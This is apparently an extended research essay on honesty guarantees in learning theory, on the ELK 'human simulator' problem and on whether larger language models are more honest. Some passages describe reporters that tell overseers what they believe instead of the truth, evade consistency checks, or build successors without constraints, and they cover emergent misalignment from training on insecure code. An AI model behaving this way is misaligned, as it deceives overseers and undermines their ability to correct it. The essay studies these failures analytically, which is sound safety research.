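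The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, any agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds can have regret approaching 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the line into many short sections, each with its own correct action. An answer in one section doesn't help in the others, and there are far more sections than questions. Each wrong guess does little harm, but over enough rounds the wrong guesses together make catastrophe nearly certain.

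### What the mentor has to supply

Since regret compares the agent with the mentor, the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. A mentor who makes a fatal mistake once in 100,000 rounds has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving a million rounds, so an agent that fails at once has a regret of less than 0.00005 against that mentor. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a million rounds, the mentor can make at most about one fatal mistake in 100 million rounds. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

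Suppose instead that the mentor is perfectly honest but outside the class, and that the best policy in the class departs from the mentor on 2 per cent of inputs. In the example with points on a line, the agent could depart from the mentor 20,000 times. Each departure could add a loss of up to 0.0001, for a total of up to 2. Regret can't exceed 1 anyway, so the argument no longer guarantees anything. Requiring much closer matches would reduce the possible loss, but reducing it to 0.01 would require matches within 0.0000005, and at that distance the bound on the number of questions exceeds the number of rounds.

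The local generalisation assumption can also fail for honesty. "Is the monitor on server A working?" and "Is the monitor on server B working?" are nearly the same text, but their honest answers may be opposite. For the assumption to hold, the input would have to include information about the servers' states, and the representation would have to place the two questions far apart whenever those states differ. The agent doesn't need to know the value of L, but it does need a reliable measure of similarity.

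### When mistakes are irreversible

The theorem above compares agent and mentor on the same inputs, so it can leave out the harm from actions that lead the agent into worse situations, as with the tangled software design. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments where actions have lasting effects and nobody resets the agent. Agent and mentor begin in the same state, and each then faces the consequences of their own actions. Regret is the difference in their total rewards, which makes it policy regret with the mentor as comparator.

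An agent on its own cannot guarantee low regret here because it may have no way to tell which irreversible action is better, as in the earlier choice between two designs. A mentor who knows the better action can show it to the agent.

The proof reuses the earlier algorithm and splits regret into a part due to worse actions and a part due to worse states. If similar states also lead to similar consequences, the guarantee against catastrophe limits how far the agent's chance of being in any set of states can fall below the mentor's, so the shortfall in each round is small. Over T rounds, regret is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions. Both regret and the number of questions are sublinear in T. For a million rounds, the regret formula gives about 32,000 with one dimension and 534,000 with ten.

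The mentor's policy still has to belong to a known, learnable class. The mentor may be suboptimal, but then the agent is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as that mentor. Plaut and colleagues point out that a 2019 algorithm by Kosoy approaches the best possible reward, rather than just the mentor's, if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. But the algorithm requires a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses about the environment.

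### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the measure of similarity with pessimism. The agent considers every environment that a computer program could generate, giving more weight to shorter programs. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible to receive a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes a novel plan could improve its rewards only slightly but could lead to a reward of −L.

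Mentors take over when the agent's predicted value (its expected average reward, with later rewards counting for less) drops to −1 or below. If L is 1,000, this happens once the agent assigns about a 0.2 per cent chance to receiving −1,000 from then on. Mentors also take over at random, with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent can learn from what they do. The overall share of steps that mentors control tends to zero.

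Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. That is on the order of 10,000 steps in a million. The comparison at each step starts from the situation the agent is already in, so earlier harm doesn't count. A separate safety result has to cover that harm. For any event E that a program can recognise from the record of actions and observations, the agent is never the first to bring E about, as long as

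L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. Every additional bit doubles the L required.

This result applies poorly to false statements, because a program can recognise one only if the record contains enough information to show that it is false. A mentor who is sometimes dishonest also weakens the protection, because the agent may bring about the n-th occurrence of E once n × log₂²(n + 1) exceeds L/2^(K(E) + C). If that ratio is 1,000, the agent may cause the next occurrence after the first 36. A mentor who gives false answers 2 per cent of the time would give 36 of them in about 1,800 answers.

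The agent also can't be computed exactly. It avoids harmless novelty as well as harmful novelty, which could prevent it from achieving things its mentors can't. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

### Has the realizability assumption gone?

All three results still assume that something honest or safe is available, though they locate it in different places.

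| | Avoiding catastrophe | Irreversible environments | Golden Handcuffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | The mentor | The mentor | The best mentor |
| Mentor's policy must be in a known class | Yes | Yes | No |
| Needs a measure of similarity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assumption about the environment | Similar inputs tolerate similar actions | The same, and similar states have similar consequences | The true environment is among the agent's hypotheses |

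The first two papers still assume realizability, since the mentor's policy must be in Π. If the mentor is honest, Π therefore already contains an honest policy. The algorithm finds that policy with few questions and without trying dangerous actions, which is a real achievement, but it doesn't help a developer whose class has no such policy. Golden Handcuffs drops the requirement on the policy class, but it relies instead on mentors who avoid the bad event and on a set of hypotheses so broad that no computer can use it exactly.

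A developer without an honest policy in the class can still build an honest system by letting the model ask for help indefinitely. The selective policy from the first example could send the 30 per cent of inputs it can't answer to an expert instead of abstaining. With a reliable expert, the combined system would give 7,000 false answers in a million rounds, but it would consult the expert 300,000 times, and that number would grow in proportion to the deployment's length.

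## In theory, does a larger model class restore an honest comparator?

A developer can train a larger model that might be able to answer difficult questions, instead of sending them to an expert indefinitely. If the larger class contains every policy in the smaller one, its lowest dishonesty rate cannot be higher, because it still includes the most honest of the old policies. This is the simplest argument that a larger model restores an honest comparator. But regret bounds compare the learner with the policy that has the lowest measured loss, which may not be the most honest one, and a larger class usually takes more data to learn.

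### What extra capacity can add

Standard neural networks form nested classes. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) studies ReLU networks, whose units output zero when their input is negative. A larger ReLU network can reproduce a smaller one in a huge number of ways, for example by giving its extra units weights of zero and having its extra layers copy their input. Nesting is less certain for two models that a company releases a year apart, because a new architecture may be unable to express some of the old policies.

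The trigram model shows how much a larger class can help. Kalai and colleagues derive its error rate by turning text generation into a classification problem: given a prompt and an ending, is the ending valid? Half the test cases are valid and half are not. Any language model can act as a classifier if it accepts an ending whenever the ending's probability is above some threshold. Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any model in the family can achieve in this way. If every prompt has exactly one right ending and at least C possible endings, then

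share of wrong endings ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

The proof uses a random threshold between 0 and 1, so the classifier accepts an ending of probability 0.7 70 per cent of the time. The classifier's average error rate is then closely related to the model's, and the two are equal when C is 2.

In the earlier example, the two prompts differ only in their first word, "She" or "He", and the possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", so C is 2. A trigram model's probabilities for the endings don't depend on the first word, so each ending gets the same probability after both prompts. Whatever the threshold, the model accepts an ending after both prompts or rejects it after both, and is wrong for one of them. So opt is 1/2, and the model gets at least 2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or half, of the endings wrong.

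A model that sees the previous eight words can tell "She" from "He" and get every ending right. The class of eight-word models also contains every trigram model, since a model can ignore the extra words. Enlarging the class therefore lowers the best available error rate from 50 per cent to zero. But Kalai and colleagues note that the data such models need grows exponentially with the number of words they see. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word contexts and 10³² eight-word contexts, far too many to learn one by one.

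### The price in data

The same tradeoff appears in Hedge's bound. Suppose the overseer catches every dishonest answer. A small class has ln N = 100, and its best policy is dishonest 5 per cent of the time. A larger class has ln N = 10,000, and its best policy is dishonest 1 per cent of the time.

| Class | Best policy | Bound after 1 million rounds | Bound after 100 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
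| Small | 5% | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Large | 1% | 8.1% | 1.7% |

After a million rounds, learning adds at most 7.1 percentage points in the large class and 0.7 in the small one, so the small class has the better guarantee. From about 2.5 million rounds, the large class has the better guarantee.

Hedge's bound probably overstates the extra regret from using a larger class. Ignoring constant factors, the small-loss bound described earlier gives about 5.2 per cent for the small class and 3 per cent for the large one after a million rounds, so the large class already has the better guarantee by then.

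Enlarging the model class can raise the number of samples needed much more in long tasks where the model learns only from the results of its own actions. For example, going from the class of alarm policies to all policies for the same 20-step task raises the minimum number of samples by a factor of about 50,000. Li shows that such an increase can remain even when the environment is easy to explore by a standard measure.

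### Choosing the size of the class

A developer who doesn't know in advance how large a class to use can let the data decide. The standard method for a fixed sample is structural risk minimisation, which Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018), in *Parameter-Free Online Learning via Model Selection*, trace to work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971. One version works as follows:

1. Arrange the classes so that each contains the one before it, and give each a weight. The weights must add up to no more than 1.
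2. For each policy, take its loss on the sample and add a penalty, which is a bound on how far that loss could be from the policy's true expected loss. The penalty is higher for larger classes and for classes with less weight.
3. Choose the policy with the lowest total.

With a million graded examples and equal weights on the two classes above, the best policy in the small class would have a total of about 5.7 per cent and the best in the large class about 8.1 per cent, so the method would choose the one from the small class. With 100 million examples, it would choose the one from the large class. Considering both classes barely increases the penalty, because a weight of one-half adds only ln 2, or about 0.7, to ln N, which is 100 for the small class and 10,000 for the large one.

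An online learner cannot use one part of the data to find the best policy in each class and another part to choose between classes, so it needs a different method. With two classes, a simple solution is to run one copy of Hedge on each class and a third copy that chooses between them. This adds at most 589 to the regret bound after a million rounds, or 0.06 percentage points. Foster and colleagues point out that this works badly when the possible losses are much larger in some classes than in others, and they give an algorithm that handles this case.

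So if the overseer's grades are accurate, a learner given a larger class as well does nearly as well as it would with the small class alone, and it can benefit from the larger class once there is enough data.

### Networks with more weights than data

Modern neural networks complicate the classical picture because they can be large enough to fit even random labels. A bound based on the size of such a class guarantees almost nothing, yet the networks often do well on new data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older theory can explain this if the bound depends on the policy that training selects. For losses between 0 and 1 and n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

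expected loss ≤ sample loss + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where P is the weight that the developer gave to the selected policy before seeing the data. This is structural risk minimisation with every policy in a class of its own. The weights can favour policies that compress well. If a trained policy compresses to 10,000 bits, the bound adds about 5.9 percentage points to its sample loss for a million examples, whether the network has a million weights or a billion.

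Wilson calls a preference of this kind a soft inductive bias, because it favours simple policies without ruling out complicated ones. He illustrates this with a 15th-order polynomial that has a larger penalty on higher-order terms. It matched or beat both a second-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one in all his tests, which varied the amount of data and the complexity of the true curve. Large networks seem to have a similar preference without an added penalty. Wilson cites evidence that larger language models have a stronger bias towards simplicity than smaller ones, though he calls the reason an open question.

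Madhow and Wang offer a partial explanation. They consider a learner that picks weights at random from all the settings that fit the training data. If a small network also fits, the large network can imitate it in so many ways that these imitations make up most of the available settings. For a true rule that a network of width w and depth d can express, a network of width W and depth D then has an error rate of at most about

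w × d × W × D / n

ignoring logarithms and constants. If w is 10, d is 3, W is 1,000 and D is 10, this comes to 1 per cent with 30 million examples. Doubling W roughly quadruples the number of weights in the large network but only doubles the bound. Nobody trains networks by picking weights at random, but the result suggests that good generalisation need not depend on special properties of the training algorithm.

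A similar result holds online. Foster and colleagues' bound on regret against any one policy over T rounds is of order √(T ln(T/P)), where P is now that policy's starting weight. If the starting weight is one in a thousand, the bound after a million rounds is about 4,550, ignoring constants, however many other policies the class contains.

These results make the drawbacks of larger classes look smaller, but they concern how well the learner fits the overseer's labels. Madhow and Wang also let an adversary corrupt m of the n labels, which adds about W × d × m / n to the bound. In the example above, one bad label in 1,000 raises the bound above 100 per cent. The outcome can be worse if the mistakes follow a simple pattern. Suppose the overseer always believes what a camera shows, and a small network can express the resulting labels. The original theorem then applies with the overseer's beliefs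 as the "true rule", and guarantees that the large network will learn the overseer's mistakes.

### Which causes does capacity cure?

A larger class helps only with some of the reasons for lacking an honest policy.

| Why the honest policy is missing | Example | Does more capacity help? |
|---|---|---|
| The class cannot express it | A trigram model choosing between "her" and "his" | Yes |
| The data lack the facts | Birthdays that appear rarely or never | No |
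| The answer needs too much computation | Decrypting a message without the key | Partly |
| The measured loss is faulty | A test that rewards guessing | No |

For rare facts, Kalai and colleagues' birthday result comes from a bound that applies to any learning algorithm, whatever its model class, when the facts follow no pattern. Let s be the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, n. Let K be the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With probability at least 99 per cent,

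error rate ≥ s − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − miscalibration

With 100 million examples and s at 20 per cent, a perfectly calibrated model gives false answers at least 18 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate in this case is at most about 20.1 per cent, so the bound is nearly tight.

The share of facts that appear exactly once in the data is a good estimate of the chance that the next question is about someone whose birthday the data never gave. The model's weights can't contain any information about that birthday. A larger model may have the capacity to store more of the facts in its data, but for the missing ones it needs more data or a search tool, or else it has to abstain.

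A larger model class helps with some computational problems but not others. More layers, or more steps of written reasoning, let a model carry out longer calculations, as when DeepSeek-R1 counted letters by spelling out the word. Kalai and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a model has to decrypt messages without being told the secret key. If there are a million possible messages and the model cannot tell right decryptions from wrong ones more than 50.5 per cent of the time, then a calibrated model must be wrong about 99 per cent of the time. A large enough class contains a policy that decrypts every message, because the key could be built into the weights, but no efficient training method can find that policy if the encryption is secure.

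For oversight, a faulty loss is the most serious of these causes, because more capacity can make its effects worse. Kalai and colleagues observe that language models reproduce errors from their training text. If the text repeats a misconception, a model that repeats it has a lower loss than one that corrects it. A larger model can fit more of these misconceptions.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

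*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes how a model could learn to satisfy an overseer without being honest. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Humans train the reporter by labelling examples.

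The report contrasts two reporters:

- The direct translator finds the part of the predictor that represents where the diamond is, and puts that information into words.
- The human simulator works out what a human would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the predictor has to represent the theft to forecast the video correctly. The translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, while the simulator's answer is what a human would think, which is that the diamond is still there.

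When the human labels are all correct, the honest reporter and the simulator both have zero loss, so the loss does not favor the honest one. If a human mislabels even one example, the simulator reproduces the mistake and has the lower loss.

Whether the simulator is simple enough to be in the class may depend on the predictor's size. The simulator needs a model of human reasoning, whose complexity stays about the same as the predictor grows. The translator has to connect human concepts to the predictor's representation of the world. If the predictor represents a room as a collection of atoms, even counting the people in it could require a complicated translation. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to this complexity, so a larger predictor could make the translator harder to express than the simulator.

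### How a larger class can lead to a less honest comparator

Suppose an overseer marks yes-or-no answers according to what she believes, and she is mistaken about 5 per cent of the questions. A small model class contains only a crude policy, which answers 4 per cent of the questions falsely, all of them ones she judges correctly. It also loses marks on the 5 per cent where it is right and she is wrong, so its measured loss is 9 per cent. A medium class adds a perfect translator, and a large class also adds a simulator that always says what the overseer believes.

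| Class | Lowest dishonesty rate available | Lowest measured loss | Comparator | Comparator's dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4% | 9% | Crude policy | 4% |
| Medium | 0% | 5% | Translator | 0% |
| Large | 0% | 0% | Simulator | 5% |

Enlarging the model class from small to medium restores an honest comparator, as the argument for larger models implies. Enlarging it again, from medium to large, replaces that comparator with one that is less honest than the crude policy, even though the translator is still in the class. A developer who saw only the measured loss would think the model had improved both times.

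As with policies A and B earlier, the regret bound now favors the simulator over the honest policy. A learner that meets Hedge's bound must follow the simulator in nearly every round, so it will give close to 50,000 dishonest answers in a million rounds.

The medium class does well only because it happens to leave out the simulator. A developer cannot count on finding such a class, since the simulator might become expressible before the translator. The same problem can arise in debate if only one side gets a larger class, because a more capable Alice may find false arguments that Bob cannot refute.

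### The honest comparator has to remain competitive

The claim that a larger class cannot raise the lowest dishonesty rate assumes that the questions stay the same. But a more capable model makes more complicated plans, which overseers then have to ask about. Suppose a small model designs ten-step experiments, which an honest policy in its class can explain, and a larger model designs thousand-step experiments. The old policy is still in the larger class and is still honest about ten-step experiments, but it may not be able to explain the longer ones.

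Christiano's low-stakes argument includes this moving standard, since M* is an aligned model of competitive ability. *Eliciting latent knowledge* similarly requires that an honest system take only slightly more computation to train than an unaligned one. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this will always be easy. In their example, training a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, could take much less computation than training a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If so, each increase in size would make an honest policy possible for the old tasks but also create new tasks that don't have one yet.

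A developer could use only models small enough to have an honest policy. Christiano and colleagues worry that someone else would have a strong incentive to deploy a more capable system anyway.

### Can better training favour the translator?

Christiano and colleagues argue only that training could produce a human simulator. They reject a training method once they can think of one plausible case in which it fails, without claiming that such cases are likely. They find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would learn to translate, since the predictor has already done most of the computation needed to answer them. They also consider several ways to make this more likely.

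One approach is to collect better labels. An operator who secretly tampers with the camera knows what really happened, even if an observer watching the video does not. For example, the operator might exploit one of 100 possible software vulnerabilities, while the observer thinks of only a few others and misses it. A reporter that imitates this observer would get the answer wrong and score worse than the translator. But a better simulator could check all 100 vulnerabilities and answer correctly during training. It would fail later, when the AI used a method that depends on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach the humans more, but ordinary training might still produce new knowledge faster than the assistants could explain it.

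Another option is to penalise complexity. This helps if the translator is simpler than the simulator, but the effect may not last as the data grow. Suppose the translator compresses to 20,000 bits and the simulator to 50,000, and the overseer mislabels 1 per cent of the examples. The penalties below come from the formula in Wilson's paper, without the small term for δ.

| Examples | Translator: sample loss + penalty | Simulator: sample loss + penalty | Choice |
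|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% + 8.3% = 9.3% | 0% + 13.2% = 13.2% | Translator |
| 100 million | 1% + 0.8% = 1.8% | 0% + 1.3% = 1.3% | Simulator |

The choice switches from the translator to the simulator at about 23 million examples, because structural risk minimisation reduces the complexity penalty as evidence accumulates, and the overseer's mistakes count as evidence for the simulator. A developer could keep the penalty fixed, but this would also exclude honest policies that need the extra complexity. If the translator is more complex than the simulator, the penalty favours the simulator from the start.

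Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computation. The simulator has to reason through the whole situation as a human would, whereas the translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning. This advantage could grow with the predictor, but only if the training questions are hard enough that the simulator needs a lot of computation to answer them. They leave the design of such questions to further research.

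A developer can also check whether answers to different questions are consistent. If two situations are almost identical but only one contains visible signs of tampering, a simulator might report tampering only in that one. But a more sophisticated simulator could learn to make its answers consistent. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a related proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend strongly on the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers and describing a randomly chosen situation that fits what the camera shows.

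The most direct remedy is to correct the labels. In the example with three classes, the translator becomes the comparator again once the overseer corrects more than half of her mistakes. She could also carefully audit a random sample of questions and reject every policy that answers any of them falsely. A policy that is dishonest at least 5 per cent of the time passes n audits with probability at most e^(−0.05n). To be 99 per cent sure of rejecting every such policy in a class of N policies, the overseer must audit about (ln N + 4.6)/0.05 questions. That is about 2,100 questions when ln N = 100 and 200,000 when ln N = 10,000.

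A larger class therefore requires, among other things, additional trustworthy labels, which cost much more than ordinary ones. A strong preference for simple policies could reduce the number needed, as in Wilson's bound, if the honest policy is simple. But the audit has to include the kinds of question on which the translator and the simulator disagree, and someone has to know the true answers. In the hardest cases that Christiano and colleagues describe, humans cannot find those answers even with the help of AI.

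## Are larger models more honest in practice?

Larger language models are more accurate in most tests, but they are not reliably more honest. How much a model lies or guesses seems to depend heavily on how the developer trained it. Before paying for a larger model, a developer therefore needs to find out whether the current one is dishonest because its model class contains no honest policy or because of how it was trained.

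### Knowledge and lying

TruthfulQA, a test from 2022, uses questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues recount that scores at first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated more misconceptions. Scores later rose with even larger models. But TruthfulQA mostly measures whether a model's beliefs are correct, so the later rise may only reflect larger models' greater knowledge.

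MASK separates honesty from accuracy by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its statements without it. Ren and colleagues compared the scores of 27 models from five families with the computation used to train them. Models trained with more computation were generally more accurate but lied more often. The rank correlation (1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite) with training computation was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty.

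Part of that second result may come from how MASK counts lies. A model with no consistent belief about a fact can't lie about it, and larger models hold consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief on 50 per cent of questions and lies on half of those, while a large model has one on 90 per cent and lies on 40 per cent of those. The large model lies on 36 per cent of all questions and the small one on 25 per cent, even though the large model lies less often when it has a consistent belief.

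A normalised score avoids this problem by counting only questions on which the model has an identifiable belief. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives normalised scores for Code World Model, a language model for programming, and several other models. Code World Model scored around 45 per cent, similar to most of the others, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3 per cent.

Training computation rises with both the number of weights and the amount of data, and the 27 models also differ in age and training method, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of size.

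Models of the same size can differ a lot in honesty. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 have the same architecture and number of weights, but V3 lied on 53.5 per cent of MASK's examples and R1 on 42.9 per cent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a later MASK-based study that found quite different levels of honesty among models of similar size and accuracy from different families.

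Researchers have also made models more honest without making them larger. When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest before each prompt, the honesty score rose by 12.2 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 for Llama-2-13B. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a stronger method, which shifts a model's internal activations in an "honest" direction while it writes. The best of three versions raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of honest answers on MASK from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent, with smaller gains on questions about statistics. These methods add hardly any capacity to the model, so a lack of capacity can't explain most of the dishonesty they removed.

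### Answering the unanswerable

A model can be dishonest in the wider sense without contradicting a belief, for instance by making up an answer to a question that has none. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller and a larger model from each of five families, with 3 to 14 billion weights. It used 1,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, from each of three datasets. One dataset includes questions about unsolved problems and future events, another supplies a passage that may not contain the answer, and the third sometimes leaves out a document needed for a chain of reasoning.

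Before writing anything, a model assigns a score to every token that could come first. Nguyen and colleagues picked out 17 tokens that typically begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unfortunately". They subtracted the highest score among these from the highest score among all other tokens. If the result (the margin) is zero or more, they count the model as answering. This agreed with the model's full reply 97.6 per cent of the time. They then calculated three figures:

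- False commitment (FC) is the share of unanswerable questions that the model answers.
- False abstention is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains.
- Separation is the chance that a random answerable question has a higher margin than a random unanswerable one. A model that could not tell them apart would score 50 per cent.

The table gives the averages over the three datasets, with the smaller model first.

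| Family | Weights (billions) | False commitment | False abstention | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 4 → 9 | 34.4% → 10.7% | 26.9% → 45.4% | 76.1% → 82.1% |
| Llama 3 | 3 → 8 | 31.5% → 20.8% | 38.9% → 45.5% | 72.3% → 80.9% |
| Phi-4 | 4 → 14 | 32.2% → 16.2% | 21.3% → 36.7% | 81.3% → 85.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 → 12 | 41.1% → 26.3% | 24.8% → 16.0% | 75.0% → 87.8% |
| Ministral 3 | 3 → 14 | 23.7% → 35.6% | 29.2% → 9.4% | 81.8% → 87.5% |

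Judged by FC alone, the larger model is more honest in four families and less honest in Ministral. A later experiment by the same researchers found the same pattern in the unmodified models. From the smaller model to the larger, FC fell from 33.7 to 22.4 per cent for Llama and from 38.0 to 12.7 per cent for Qwen, but rose from 25.2 to 38.0 per cent for Ministral.

However, FC depends on both how well a model recognises unanswerable questions and how cautious it is. Separation, or how well a model tells the questions apart, improves with size in every family, but the larger Ministral model is also much more likely to answer. The larger Qwen, Llama and Phi models abstain more often on all questions, which accounts for part of their improvement in FC. Only Gemma improves on both kinds of error. If the two kinds count equally, the larger model makes fewer errors in all five families, though for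 Phi-4 the difference is only 0.3 percentage points.

Two models per family are too few to establish a trend, and the two may differ in more than size. The two Llama models, for example, come from different releases.

The study also gives evidence that training leaves some of a model's ability unused. Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a small set of components, typically about 5 per cent of the model. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Tripling the output of the abstaining components lowered average FC from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent but raised false abstention from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent, so the change mainly made the models more cautious.

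A small classifier that reads the components' outputs made the right decision about whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more often than the models themselves. False abstention fell to 12.7 per cent, which implies that FC fell only to about 24.5 per cent. Even logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, gained 10.6 points. A rule this simple needs very little capacity, so the models could probably have made many of these decisions correctly at their existing size. The classifier was trained on similar questions, though, and its average gain on two new datasets was 6.9 points.

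Tests with invented names cover a wider range of model sizes. Jung and Gonen asked five Qwen 3 models where invented entities, such as events, were located. The share of replies in which the model failed to abstain fell from 33 per cent at 1.7 billion weights to 16 per cent at 14 billion, then rose to 43 per cent at 32 billion. For Llama 3, the share rose from 4 per cent at 8 billion weights to 36 per cent at 70 billion, and the larger model did worse on seven of the eight kinds of question. The smaller Llama model's low rate may partly reflect its general caution.

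### Guessing by leading models

More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics. Models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The firm calls its measure of guessing the "hallucination rate":

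guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed at 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A month earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

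The number of false answers a user receives depends on how much a model knows as well as on its guessing rate, because a model that knows more has fewer questions left to guess at. Carbon answers 58 per cent of the questions correctly and Argon 48 per cent, so they give false answers to about 5 and 2 per cent of all questions. Opus 5.5 has a net score (correct minus wrong answers, per 100 questions) of 48, which, with its guessing rate, implies that it answers about 65 per cent of questions correctly and 17 per cent wrongly. It knows more than Carbon but gives nearly four times as many false answers.

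Claude Fable 5.1, the model with the most correct answers in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, guesses even more. It is right on 68 per cent of questions and has a net score of 46, which implies that it is wrong on 22 per cent and guesses at about 69 per cent of the questions it can't answer correctly.

These differences suggest that training choices matter as well as capacity. Carbon, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra have similar scores on the firm's index of general ability, so it is unlikely that only one is large enough to learn when to abstain. A much weaker model can also guess less than a stronger one. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16 per cent of questions correctly but had a guessing rate of 26 per cent. GPT-5 answered 39 per cent correctly and had a guessing rate of 81 per cent. Many tests reward guessing, and a developer that does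 the same during training could produce such a gap at any model size.

The comparison can't completely isolate the effect of training choices, because the models also differ in architecture and data, and their developers don't publish model sizes. It is also weak evidence about lying. gpt-oss-120b, which did so well on MASK, had a high guessing rate in Jackson and colleagues' test. It seldom contradicted its beliefs under pressure but often answered when it had no sound belief to report.

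### Restricting what training can change

The clearest way to test whether limited capacity causes bad behaviour is to limit it deliberately. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment of this kind. Earlier researchers had found that a model trained to write insecure code could also start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They had used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a correction to them. The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank, r, limits how complicated it can be:

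new weights = W + BA

In a rank-r correction, B has r columns and A has r rows. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank-2 correction has only 16,384 adjustable numbers. A rank-50 correction has 409,600, and a rank-512 correction has about 4.2 million.

FAR.AI's researchers suspected that a restricted correction has little room to learn the specific skill of writing insecure code, so training can instead strengthen a general persona, already in the model, that would write such code. Strengthening that persona would also change the model's answers on other subjects. They predicted that misalignment would peak at intermediate ranks, because a very low rank leaves too little room to learn anything new and a high rank lets the model learn the skill itself. They tested ranks from 2 to 512 and found the peak near 50.

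If this explanation is right, the comparator in a class that is too small can fit the training data by becoming worse in general. A larger class could then help even with the same data. But rank limits only how far training can move a model from its starting point, and the base model already had a lot of capacity. The experiment also measured general misalignment, which includes more than dishonesty.

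Other results make the role of rank less clear. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* used three new datasets and produced broad misalignment both with a single rank-1 correction and by training all the weights, even in a model with 0.5 billion weights. So the problem can occur at very low rank and also without any restriction on rank. The base model matters too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it "far from universal" in 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion weights.

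### Training on known honest answers

A developer who finds that a model is dishonest can run several tests to see whether the model class or the training is the cause. The most direct test is to collect questions with known answers, train the model on honest replies to some of them, and measure how often it is dishonest on the rest. When the model doesn't know the answer, the honest reply is "I don't know".

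If the dishonesty rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent on the held-out questions, the class contains a much more honest policy for questions of that kind, and the original training did not produce it. The developer can then look for a better loss or better data before paying for a larger model. Steering and honesty prompts can test for the same thing with less compute.

Failure is harder to interpret, because the class might not contain an honest policy or gradient descent might not have found one. If training still fails from several different starting points, and with all the weights trained instead of a low-rank correction, the second explanation is less likely but not ruled out. A proof that no setting of the weights could work, like the one for trigram models, would show that the class is at fault, but nobody has such a proof for the honesty of large networks.

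Good results can also be misleading. A model with billions of weights can memorise 10,000 honest replies without learning a rule that applies to other questions, so its honesty has to be tested on held-out questions. These also have to resemble the questions the developer cares about, because a human simulator would correctly answer every question that humans can. Training on answers that state facts the model does not know may also teach it to guess.

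### Varying size and data separately

A developer can also train a set of models that differ only in size and amount of data. Released models are a poor substitute because companies usually change size and data together, along with much else. The table gives invented dishonesty rates for three simple cases.

| Main problem | Small model, less data | Small model, more data | Large model, less data | Large model, more data |
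|---|---|---|---|---|
| The class is too small | 12% | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| There is too little data | 12% | 5% | 13% | 5% |
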